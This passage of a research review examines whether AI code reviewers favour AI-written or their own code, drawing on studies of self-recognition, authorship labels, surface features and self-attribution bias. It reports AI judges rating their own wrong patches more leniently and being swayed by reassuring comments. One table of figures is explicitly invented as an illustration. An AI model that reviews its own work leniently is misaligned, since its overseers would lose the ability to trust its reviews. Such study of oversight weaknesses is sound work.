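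The study's most serious gap for this question is that it includes no human-written pull requests. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on each of its own pull requests, but without a figure for human-written ones, we can't tell whether that number might be a sign of leniency or strictness toward AI code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) is about human reviewers, but it includes a rough version of the missing comparison. It compares 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests from the same GitHub projects. AI reviewers commented on 65% of the agent-written pull requests and 49% of the human-written ones. When they commented, they left an average of 2.66 comments on agent-written pull requests and 2.05 on human-written ones.

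So AI reviewers, if anything, left more comments on AI-written code. But Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size of the changes, and a modest difference in size would be enough to reverse the result. If the average agent-written change had 300 lines and the average human-written one had 200, the reviewers would have left 0.9 comments per 100 lines of agent-written code and 1.0 per 100 lines of human-written code.

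*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed AI reviewers' comments on particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects and checked whether the author then changed the code to address them. On agent-written code, 30.9% of comments led to such a change without further discussion, compared with 24.5% on human-written code. The first figure rests on only 928 conversations, against 154,469 for the second, and in 94% of the 928 the same agent had written the code. The AI reviewers may have made better points about AI code, or the agents may have been more willing than people to do whatever a reviewer asked, even when the reviewer was wrong.

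Another problem with all these comparisons is that "human-written" means only that the pull request came from a person's account. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such code may be partly or largely AI-written. Duma and colleagues found and removed 1,044 pull requests in their human sample that agents or other bots had created, but they could catch only those that left a trace. The more AI-written code the human group contains, the smaller any measured difference between the two groups will be.

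### How people review AI-written code

A difference in how AI reviewers judge AI-written and human-written code would mean more if people reviewing the same code didn't show it too. But people say they treat the two differently. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they start out trusting AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If part of a change remained uncertain and there was no time to check it, 44% would typically block the pull request if it came from an AI, compared with 19% if it came from a person.

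People appear to review agent-written code less strictly than human-written code. In the projects that Duma and colleagues studied, people took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. But when the author was an agent, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% when the author was a person. Excluding those instructions and routine commands to other software, people wrote about 1.4 comments per agent-written pull request they took part in, compared with 2.4 per human-written one. These counts still include remarks like "thanks", and they would miss a reviewer who read a change closely and approved it without comment.

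Zhong and colleagues found that conversations ran 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. They also report that 17.5% of people's comments on AI code led directly to a change, against 47.6% on human code. These figures aren't really comparable, so the gap doesn't show that agents ignore their reviewers. About two-thirds of the conversations on AI code continued with a reply from an AI agent, and the 17.5% excludes any later changes. Among conversations that ended without such a reply, about 52% of those on AI code and 48% of those on human code led to a change.

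Reviewers may also be easier on AI-written code than the survey indicates. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang (2026) found that agents were more likely than people to write new code where they could have reused existing code, yet reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were more neutral or positive in tone. Huang suggests that the code looks plausible enough to hide the redundancy. Reviewers may also see no point in expressing warmth or annoyance to a machine.

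Expectations about AI can change what a reviewer looks for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 participants (37.5%) said they applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected it to produce fewer logic errors and more untidy code, while those who trusted it less looked harder for logic errors. It is less clear whether this changes their final decision. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect.

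### A test that would isolate authorship

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose controlled experiments in which known models review equivalent code changes with known bugs added, without being told whether a human or an AI wrote them. To answer the question in full, such an experiment would also need to test every combination of real and stated author, human or AI.

Matching matters because many things besides authorship affect whether a reviewer finds a bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* measured several of them. A reviewer's odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files or of how the program runs. At those odds, a reviewer that finds 50% of the hidden bugs would find 72% of the visible ones. Reviewers also did worse on larger changes and on changes meant to fix an earlier bug.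 The analysis didn't include who wrote the code. If AI-written changes are larger or their bugs are less visible, an impartial reviewer will miss more of those bugs and appear to favour AI.

People and a model should solve the same tasks in the same projects, with the people working without AI help. The experimenters keep the tasks that both solved correctly, which gives them matched pairs of correct changes. They then put the same bug into both changes in each pair, for example by removing the check that stops a second charge when the bank's reply gets lost. Code from before coding assistants is a poor substitute for new human code, because the reviewer may have seen it in training.

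The reviewer then judges every change in a fresh session, once with a label that says a person wrote it and once with a label that says an AI did. Half the labels are therefore false. These invented results are for a reviewer that runs on the same model as the AI author:

| Real author | Stated author | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20% | 14% |
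| Person | AI | 22% | 13% |
| AI | Person | 30% | 14% |
| AI | AI | 38% | 9% |

A study with honest labels would have only the top and bottom rows. Those rows show that the reviewer accepts 38% of the AI's wrong changes and 20% of the human ones, but they can't explain the 18-point gap. All four rows together make it possible to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the label. Changing the real author from human to AI while keeping the label the same adds 10 points under the "person" label and 16 under the "AI" label, an average of 13. Changing only the label from "person" to "AI" adds 2 points for human code and 8 for AI code, an average of 5. The label matters more for AI-written code, perhaps because the style makes the label believable.

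The last column helps explain the effects. When the AI's code is labelled as a person's, the reviewer misses more bugs than it does in human code but rejects the same share of correct changes (14%). A more lenient reviewer would reject fewer correct changes, so the bugs must be harder for it to see in AI-written code. When the label changes to "AI", the reviewer becomes more lenient and accepts more changes, both correct and buggy.

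This still doesn't show whether the reviewer struggles with all AI code or only with code from its own model. To find out, the experiment needs to add code from an unrelated model, and an unrelated model as a second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer also misses more bugs in the first model's code than in human code, but by 6 points instead of 10. Then probably 6 of the 10 points arise because the code is harder to review, and the other 4 because the model is reviewing its own work. Human reviewers could judge the same changes to show whether people also miss more bugs in the first model's code.

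The experiment would have to be fairly large. It would need about 290 wrong changes from each kind of author to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accepting 20% and 30% of them, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% would take about 1,100 from each. Comparing labels takes fewer changes, because the reviewer sees the same code under both labels.

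Planted bugs have the same drawback here as in Song's experiment, because they aren't the mistakes a model makes without noticing. A second set of changes should therefore contain the code authors' own mistakes, found through tests or later bug reports. These are harder to match, since people and models get different things wrong. If the reviewer caught planted bugs equally well whoever wrote the code but missed more of its own model's natural mistakes, that would suggest shared mistakes rather than a preference for AI-written code.

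## Whether an AI reviewer can tell whose code it is reading

Panickssery and colleagues attributed GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries to its ability to recognize its own writing, whereas Wataoka and colleagues pointed to a preference for familiar text. In code, this could mean preferring functions that open with a description of what they do.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A reviewer that prefers functions with descriptions should rate them just as highly when a rival model or a careful programmer wrote them, whereas a reviewer that recognises its own code should favour it over a rival's even when both are equally well described. So it matters whether models can identify their own code, and what cues they use when they try.

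### Four tests on short Python functions

The most detailed test of this on code is *Style, Not Self*, by Ehsan Barkhordar and Surendrabikram Thapa. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) solved 257 short Python problems from MBPP, 164 from a similar collection called HumanEval, and 150 data-analysis problems from DS-1000. Seven other models solved the MBPP problems only. Models then answered four kinds of question, without any training for the task:

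- Did you write this solution?
- Which of these two solutions did you write?
- Which of these two solutions did a particular named model write?
- Which of these two solutions is better? (Here the judge learned nothing about the authors.)

For every pair of solutions, Barkhordar and Thapa also tried seven simple rules that need no AI, such as choosing the longer solution, the one with a docstring (a description at the top of a function) or the one with type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes and returns). If choosing the longer solution identifies GPT-5's code as accurately as GPT-5 does, GPT-5's success is no evidence that it can recognize its own code.

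### One solution at a time

When models judged whether a single solution was their own, it was in one third of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 66.7% of the time even if it could not recognise its own code. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on its own solutions and its accuracy on other models' solutions. A model that always answers "no" gets 0% on its own code and 100% on the rest, an average of 50%. The table shows the results for MBPP.

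| Model | Said "yes" to its own code | Said "yes" to others' code | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 29% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76% | 72% | 43.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 80% | 42.5% | 53.8% |

Claude Haiku hardly ever said "yes" when asked whether code was its own, and Gemini usually did, whoever had written the code. Their raw accuracy, the highest and lowest of the five models, is therefore a poor measure of how well they recognise their own code. Balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance, ranged from 49% to 58% across all five models and all three collections. Grok scored highest on DS-1000, where it said "yes" to 89% of its own solutions and 72% of the others. Only that result and one other for Grok stayed significant after a correction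 for the number of tests, so some models may have a slight ability to recognise their own code.

GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. The model never answered "yes", and it declined to answer on 5% to 10% of the solutions, usually stating that it couldn't know. A model that was 40% sure it had written its own code and 20% sure it had written other code would also answer "no" every time, so one-word answers can't reveal the difference.

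Telling AI-written code from human-written code may be easier for a model than recognizing its own. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, asked eight models to do the former with solutions to 18 programming problems. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which AI had written the code. Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 50% because it called nearly everything AI-written, and it identified no human solutions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 8% of the time when the AI author was Amazon's CodeWhisperer, so it must have swapped the two labels almost every time. The sample is tiny and the AI authors are old, but GPT-5-mini's result suggests that some reviewers can recognize AI code in general even if they can't recognize their own.

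### Two solutions side by side

Models did much better on some pairs and much worse on others. What mattered most was whose solution was longer.

| Judge | Other author | Pairs in which the judge's solution is longer | Judge correctly picks its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% |
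| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31.0% |

Across the 14 combinations of judge and opponent, the correlation between the last two columns was 0.93. A judge's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in the share of pairs in which its own solution was longer. The combinations aren't independent, because they share judges and problems, but the correlation is still at least 0.90 when any one judge is left out.

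GPT-5 identified its own code in 82% of pairs with Grok's, but this is weak evidence of self-recognition because always choosing the longer solution would have been right in 97.5% of them. GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines and always had a docstring, while Grok's averaged 7 lines and had a docstring 17% of the time. GPT-5 did no better than chance against Claude Haiku and Gemini, which document their code as thoroughly as it does.

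Of the four models tested against each other in every combination, DeepSeek wrote the shortest code, so if it could recognize its own style, it would have picked the shorter solution. It usually picked the longer one and was right only 29% to 31% of the time. Claude Haiku made the same mistake against GPT-5. Both DeepSeek and Haiku seem to have claimed the more polished-looking solution as their own.

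The average accuracy across the 14 combinations is 52.6%, which also shows how little recognition is left. The combinations are seven pairs of models, with each model in a pair taking a turn as judge, so a taste that both judges share should cancel out. If both prefer long code, for example, the one that writes longer code gains as much accuracy as the other loses, and their average stays at 50%.

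### Right styles, wrong names

Some judges did worse than chance when asked which of two solutions a named model had written. GPT-5.3-Codex, comparing solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was right 7.8% of the time when asked for the Claude solution and 31.1% of the time when asked for the Gemini solution. A judge that couldn't tell the two styles apart would score about 50%, so these scores suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex could tell them apart but attributed them to the wrong models.

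Barkhordar and Thapa checked how often the judge assigned one solution in each pair to Claude and the other to Gemini, which random answers would do half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 75% of the pairs, and on 68% of them it swapped the names. It could therefore tell the styles apart, but it usually credited them to the wrong models. It probably associated docstrings with Claude. Claude Haiku included them in 98% of its solutions, but Opus did so in only 7 of 257. The judge may instead have attributed the more polished code to the model it treated as stronger, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

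Gemini 2.5 Flash made a different mistake when it compared code by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. When asked which solution Claude wrote, it picked Claude's 77% of the time, but when asked which one DeepSeek wrote, it still picked Claude's 73% of the time. It mostly chose the longer, better documented solution, whichever model it was asked about. A test that asked only about Claude would have made it seem that Gemini could recognise Claude's code.

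In an early version of the experiment, judges could score well without recognizing the code, because the prompt mistakenly listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions. In eight of the ten runs with that prompt, judges scored between 86% and 99%. After Barkhordar and Thapa shuffled the names separately from the solutions, no judge scored above 82%.

### What remains in normalised code

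Barkhordar and Thapa normalised the MBPP solutions to find out whether judges relied on surface features. A program deleted docstrings, comments and type hints, standardised the layout, and renamed local variables v0, v1 and so on. In the shop example, the variable retry_count might become v0, but the code would still charge the customer twice. The normalised solutions passed as many tests as the originals.

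On normalised code, ten of the twelve re-tested results lay between 44% and 58%, and none differed significantly from chance after correction. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 82% to 45%. Choosing the longer solution as its own would still have been right on 85% of pairs, so GPT-5 had probably relied on documentation rather than length. DeepSeek's accuracy against GPT-5 rose from 31% to 57%, because normalisation had removed the features that misled it.

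In the two exceptions, the judges' choices followed differences in length that normalisation had not removed. Claude Haiku still did worse than chance against GPT-5 (35%) because it picked the longer solution in 65% of pairs, and its own was longer in only 16%. The ten results near 50% don't rule out some remaining ability, because their margins of error extend as far as 14 points from chance.

Information about the author survives normalisation, though, and a trained classifier can find it. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple one that counts runs of two to five characters. On the original code, it picked the right author in 74% to 100% of pairs. On normalised code, its accuracy was 93% to 96% for pairs that included GPT-5 and 58% to 83% for the others.

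Larger classifiers do even better with more code to learn from. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs by 20 models. Their classifier named the right model 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. With only five models to choose from, it was right 95.8% of the time, and its accuracy stayed above 90% after a tool had removed the code's layout or shortened its names. This is partly because each model tends to organise programs in its own way. Tihanyi and colleagues scored how similarly pairs of programs pass data between their variables, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs by the same model averaged 0.40, and pairs by different models averaged 0.19.

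In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a trained classifier distinguished GPT-4.1's C programs from GPT-4o's with 97.6% accuracy, although the two models are closely related. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences between four models' code in four languages.

Code contains signs of who wrote it, but the judges couldn't use them to identify the author when asked. Those signs might still affect a judge's verdict without the judge being able to report it. For example, a model may find its own way of organising a program more predictable, and Wataoka and colleagues found that predictability is enough to sway a judge of prose.

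### The case for recognition

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answers to 250 prompts and found more evidence that models recognise their own work. Fifty of the prompts asked for code, and the rest asked for summaries, conversation or answers to safety-related questions. Models were more accurate when they compared two answers than when they saw one, and their accuracy varied with the kind of task. These differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

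Much of the apparent recognition came from models picking the better answer as their own. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's strength by its Elo score, a rating based on people's votes on Chatbot Arena. When a judge compared two answers, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it had over the other model. Against much stronger models, judges often did worse than chance, as DeepSeek did against GPT-5.

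But quality didn't account for everything. The researchers estimated how well each judge would do against an author with the same rating, and 21 of the 23 judges came out above 50%, 17 of them clearly. A taste that all judges share can't easily explain this, because it would help some judges and hurt others. Individual tastes could explain it, if each judge likes the kind of answer it tends to write and claims the one it likes best as its own. The estimates also combine code with prose, and two models with equal ratings from chat users may not write equally good code.

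Training strengthened the link between recognition and preference. After St. Amand and colleagues taught GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to identify its own conversational answers, it ranked them 0.76 places higher when it judged quality. When they taught it to claim a Qwen model's answers as its own instead, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. They take this as a sign that preference depends on which answers the judge attributes to itself. They may be right, but the training also repeatedly rewarded the judge for choosing Qwen's style, and it may have kept doing so when it judged quality. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven versions of the training. What models learned from other tasks also carried over poorly to code.

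These results are a reason not to generalise too far from *Style, Not Self*. GPT-5 was the only leading model among its five main judges, and stronger models tended to recognise their own work better in the tests by St. Amand and colleagues. The main models' MBPP solutions were also short, averaging 7 to 20 lines. A real pull request contains more code and so more clues to who wrote it, although an author who follows the project's conventions will leave fewer. No one has run these tests on any of the strongest models of late 2026.

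### Claude's preference for its own code

The remaining question in *Style, Not Self* asked which of two solutions was better. To separate favouritism from quality, Barkhordar and Thapa had both authors judge the same pairs. For two authors X and Y,

combined self-preference = P(X's solution wins when X judges) − P(X's solution wins when Y judges)

The test compares the probability that Claude Haiku chooses its own code over DeepSeek-V3's with the probability that DeepSeek-V3 chooses Haiku's code. If both judges agree that Haiku writes better code, they both choose it and the difference is zero. If each favours its own code, the first probability rises and the second falls. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote neither solution, serves as a neutral judge to show how much of the difference comes from each author.

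| Version of the code | Claude's solution wins: Claude judges | Gemini judges | DeepSeek judges | Claude's self-preference | DeepSeek's self-preference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% | +11.8 points | −0.8 points | +11.0 points |
| Normalised | 47.8% | 48.9% | 43.5% | −1.1 points | +5.4 points | +4.3 points |

Correctness doesn't explain why Claude chose its own original code more often than the other judges did, because the combined difference was still 11.4 points on problems where both solutions passed the tests or both failed. Normalising the code made many solutions identical, which left only 184 pairs to compare, so that comparison might have missed a preference of a few points.

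Claude's preference for its own code disappeared when the code was normalised, which could mean either that Claude favours documented code or that it recognises its own code by the docstrings, which normalising removes. Comparisons between other models' solutions help separate these explanations. When exactly one of Claude's and DeepSeek's solutions had a docstring, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. When it judged Gemini against DeepSeek, it still chose the documented one 76% of the time. It also showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is just as well documented. Most of Claude's apparent favouritism was therefore a preference for documentation, even though the prompt had told judges to ignore comments and docstrings unless they affected correctness.

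The neutral judge's own bias can also affect the results. When Claude was the neutral judge between Gemini and DeepSeek, its bias toward documented code made DeepSeek appear to favour its own code by 11.4 points and Gemini appear to undervalue its own by 6.7. The combined figure, which doesn't depend on the neutral judge, was only 4.7 points and not significant.

### The same code with a different surface

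Surface features can also change a verdict when the author stays the same. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each of 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed the comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour, such as adding a comment, renaming the variables or inserting unused functions. Six models judged each version on its own. The table shows the false acceptance rate of four of the models on Python code.

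| Judge | Unchanged | Comment vouches for the code | Variables get long random names | Comments misdescribe the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 49% | 45% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 48% | 48% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 35% | 31% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 42% | 18% | 7% |

A comment that vouched for the code made every judge accept more solutions, both wrong and correct. Comments that misdescribed the task made the judges accept fewer of both. GPT-4o rejected 40% of correct solutions, up from 15%.

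Length also had its own effect. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of wrong solutions Gemini accepted from 37% to 53%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict roughly halved the average effect of the six changes on wrong code, but also lowered its accuracy on unchanged code from 72% to 67%.

If one author's code is longer or has more reassuring comments than another's, a judge like these will accept more of that author's bugs, even if it doesn't recognise the author. But the changes were artificial, and ordinary differences in style may matter less. Not all of those differences separate AI-written code from human-written code, either. Grok and DeepSeek write terse code with few docstrings, so a judge that favours documented code would rate them lower and a person who documents carefully higher.

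The judges in that experiment date from 2024, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. Models trained to reason at length did best, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 82% accuracy. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. The 2026 version of the study reports that all the models were also sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

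Some surface features are useful, such as accurate comments, which can help a reviewer follow what the code is meant to do. When Jiang and colleagues removed the comments, the average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. They call this decline significant, though one percentage point is small and a few judges improved.

The judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. In the same test, they averaged 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't gain or lose by favouring an author. Three of the judges had also written code for the test, and each scored 2 to 4 points lower on its own code than its results on the other two authors' code would predict. Gaps that small could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if models tend to miss their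 own mistakes.

A judge's preferences matter most where tests can't decide which version is better. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* compared 13 judges with developers who had chosen between two AI suggestions while they worked. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code, editing it on request and chatting about it. Even after the researchers discarded cases in which a judge's choice depended on the order of the suggestions, the best judge agreed with the developer only 68% of the time on completions, 67% in chat and 56% on edits. On a sample of 30 cases per setting, the majority view of other people matched the developer's choice 83%, 70% and 67% of the time.

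The researchers scored each pair of suggestions on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how much weight developers and judges gave to each quality. The weights differed significantly for eight qualities. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. In completions and edits, judges gave less weight than developers to how explicit and clear the code was, so the preference for documentation in *Style, Not Self* may not hold in every setting. Every suggestion came from an AI, so the study can't show whether these preferences favour AI over human authors. But if the preference for long explanations carries over to code review, an AI author could persuade an AI reviewer with a long explanation that a developer would rather not read.

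## Whether a stated or implied author changes the verdict

Other experiments keep the work the same and change only its apparent author. Researchers either state the author in a label or imply one through the conversation, for example by placing a patch (a set of edits to existing code) in the judge's own previous message. In the few experiments on code, implied authorship changed verdicts more than stated authorship did.

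### Labels on code

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the pairs of right and wrong answers from CodeJudgeBench, which cover writing code, repairing it and writing tests. The judge had to pick the better answer in each pair, and the prompt included a short note about the two. One note said that the judge's own model family had generated the first answer and a different system the second. Another credited the first answer to AlphaCode2, "a well-known model", and left the second anonymous. A third said that the first answer followed a standard expert handbook. None of the notes gave evidence that the code worked. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each note favoured the right answer half the time.

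The table shows how much each note changed the share of pairs in which Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model trained on code, picked the favoured answer. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the two orders.

| Note about the first answer | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model family wrote it | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| A well-known model wrote it | +5 | +6 | 0 |
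| It follows an expert handbook | +19 | +19 | +19 |
| Its author sounds confident | +34 | +31 | +26 |

The own-family note changed accuracy by at most 5.5 points on any task, in no consistent direction. The handbook note changed it by 15 to 23 points, and judgments always shifted towards the answer the note favoured. When that answer was a wrong repair, the judge's accuracy fell from 49% to 27%. This resembles Moon and colleagues' finding that judges accept more code with an endorsing comment.

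Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is far weaker than the models used in commercial code review. Even without a note, it chose the right answer less than half the time when that answer came second. The own-family note also had little effect on Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, but Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases. Zhao and colleagues list GPT as a third judge, but its overall shifts match Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places on every note and task. Separate measurements are very unlikely to match that closely, so the GPT results add no evidence here.

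A real reviewer usually sees one change and its author's name. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test closer to this. An AI reviewer sees the same code under different stated authors and decides whether to merge it or test it first. The post reports that Claude Opus 5 had sometimes assumed that code from Codex would have a bug before Codex had written it. Models may pick up such expectations from online arguments about which model codes best. OpenAI's gpt-oss leaned towards closed models in the test, but it recognised the names of only one open model and four closed ones, two of them GPT models.

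An AI label may also matter less to people than other facts about the author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), people rated identical code differently depending on the author's job title, but not on whether AI use was disclosed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, however, developers spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code labelled as AI-written, though they scanned it about as thoroughly as unlabelled code.

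### Labels on prose

Labels have larger effects on judgments of literary style, where a judge has no test to run. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Queneau's 1947 book retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two passages better matched the intended style.

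| Labels on the passages | People chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the AI judges had no overall preference. Swapping the labels changed their choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. The pattern held when Haverals and Martin replaced the original labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4, with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so deference to a famous writer doesn't seem to explain it. It held even when they compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human". In a larger experiment, 14 models each judged passages written by all 14, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points.

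This is compatible with Laurito and colleagues' finding that models prefer AI-written product descriptions, because their judges saw no labels. A judge can prefer the way AI writes and still mark down a text labeled as AI-written.

The same penalty appears in current models, though it is small. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in a document from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". On 90 AI-written texts, all three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names.

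The effect's direction was less consistent on four texts that Popov had written without AI. Compared with a neutral filename or "Sergey", AI names lowered the scores GPT gave by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. The judges also didn't consistently favour their own names. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but a book extract 0.56 points lower. In one small check, Claude's name raised the exam answer's score when the text was part of the prompt and lowered it when Claude opened the text as an uploaded file.

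An effect of 0.1 points would rarely change a decision unless the work was close to the pass mark. It isn't directly comparable with the 34 points in the literary experiment, which forced a choice between two passages and so magnified small preferences. The literary experiment also used older models, so the two results don't show that models have become less biased.

### "Yours" and "another model's"

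Chae and colleagues tested labels that named no model. In the second part of their story experiment, ten judges scored sets of story ingredients labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. The researchers had paired each judge's own selections with others that it had scored about equally without labels.

The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had actually made the selection. Compared with unlabelled scores, eight judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and eight gave lower scores under the "other" label. Of the two models best known for coding, Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease under the "other" label.

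The effect was smaller when the same judges reviewed research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of ten and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Chae and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect extends to tasks with checkable answers, which would include much of code review.

These results may seem to conflict with Popov's, in which judges had no steady preference for their own names. One possible reason is that a model may not know which name is its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models strongly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. The preference vanished when the researchers queried the models through an API, the channel that other software uses, where they found that models often lacked a clear sense of their identity. A judge that doesn't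 know it is Claude has no reason to favour a file named after Claude, but it could still favour something described as "your own selection", because it doesn't need to know its name to understand that phrase.

In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that report, the difference was under 0.2 points out of ten for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, larger for the older Haiku 4.5, and in between for Sonnet 4.6.

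AI judges usually rate prose lower when it is labeled as AI-written than when it is labeled as human-written, though Claude's scores for Popov's own writing are an exception. They usually rate it higher when the label credits them rather than another model. Neither pattern is established for code, where a judge can look for bugs instead of relying on the label.

### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

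After an agent writes a patch, the developer may ask it, "Is that right?" The agent then reviews the patch in the same conversation where it wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the review more lenient, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the main coding test, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects with tests that check whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that an older Llama model had failed, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each model then rated the correctness of its patches in three settings. The first was a fresh conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message as a proposed solution. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and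 rated it in a single response. In the next-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's previous message, and the user asked for a rating.

A higher rating in either of the last two settings than in the fresh conversation is a sign of self-attribution bias. The table shows how well GPT-5 separated its correct patches from its wrong ones, and the last column is one minus the AUROC.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patches | AUROC | Chance that a wrong patch outscores a correct one |
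|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11% |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 8% |

A uniform bonus wouldn't have changed the AUROC, so GPT-5 must have raised its ratings of wrong patches more than its ratings of correct ones. Part of the reason may be that correct patches already scored close to the maximum. If a correct patch gets 9 in a fresh conversation and a wrong one gets 3, the correct patch can gain at most one point, while the wrong one can gain seven. Leniency towards wrong code is the more dangerous kind, since a correct patch that scores slightly too high does no harm.

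Shared mistakes can't explain this result. The same model wrote and rated the patches in all three settings, and in a fresh conversation it could nearly always tell which were wrong. The lower scores in the other two settings must come from how it used that ability.

Still, an AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that only reads the code, and it comes from one model on one selection of problems. A reader of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers' LessWrong post, wondered why average correctness scores differed so little between code authors, and why most of the other models seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The reader asked whether AI judges might give a weak signal in this test. A weak signal wouldn't explain why GPT-5's ratings changed with the setting, but the possibility is a reason not to expect the same AUROC figures elsewhere.

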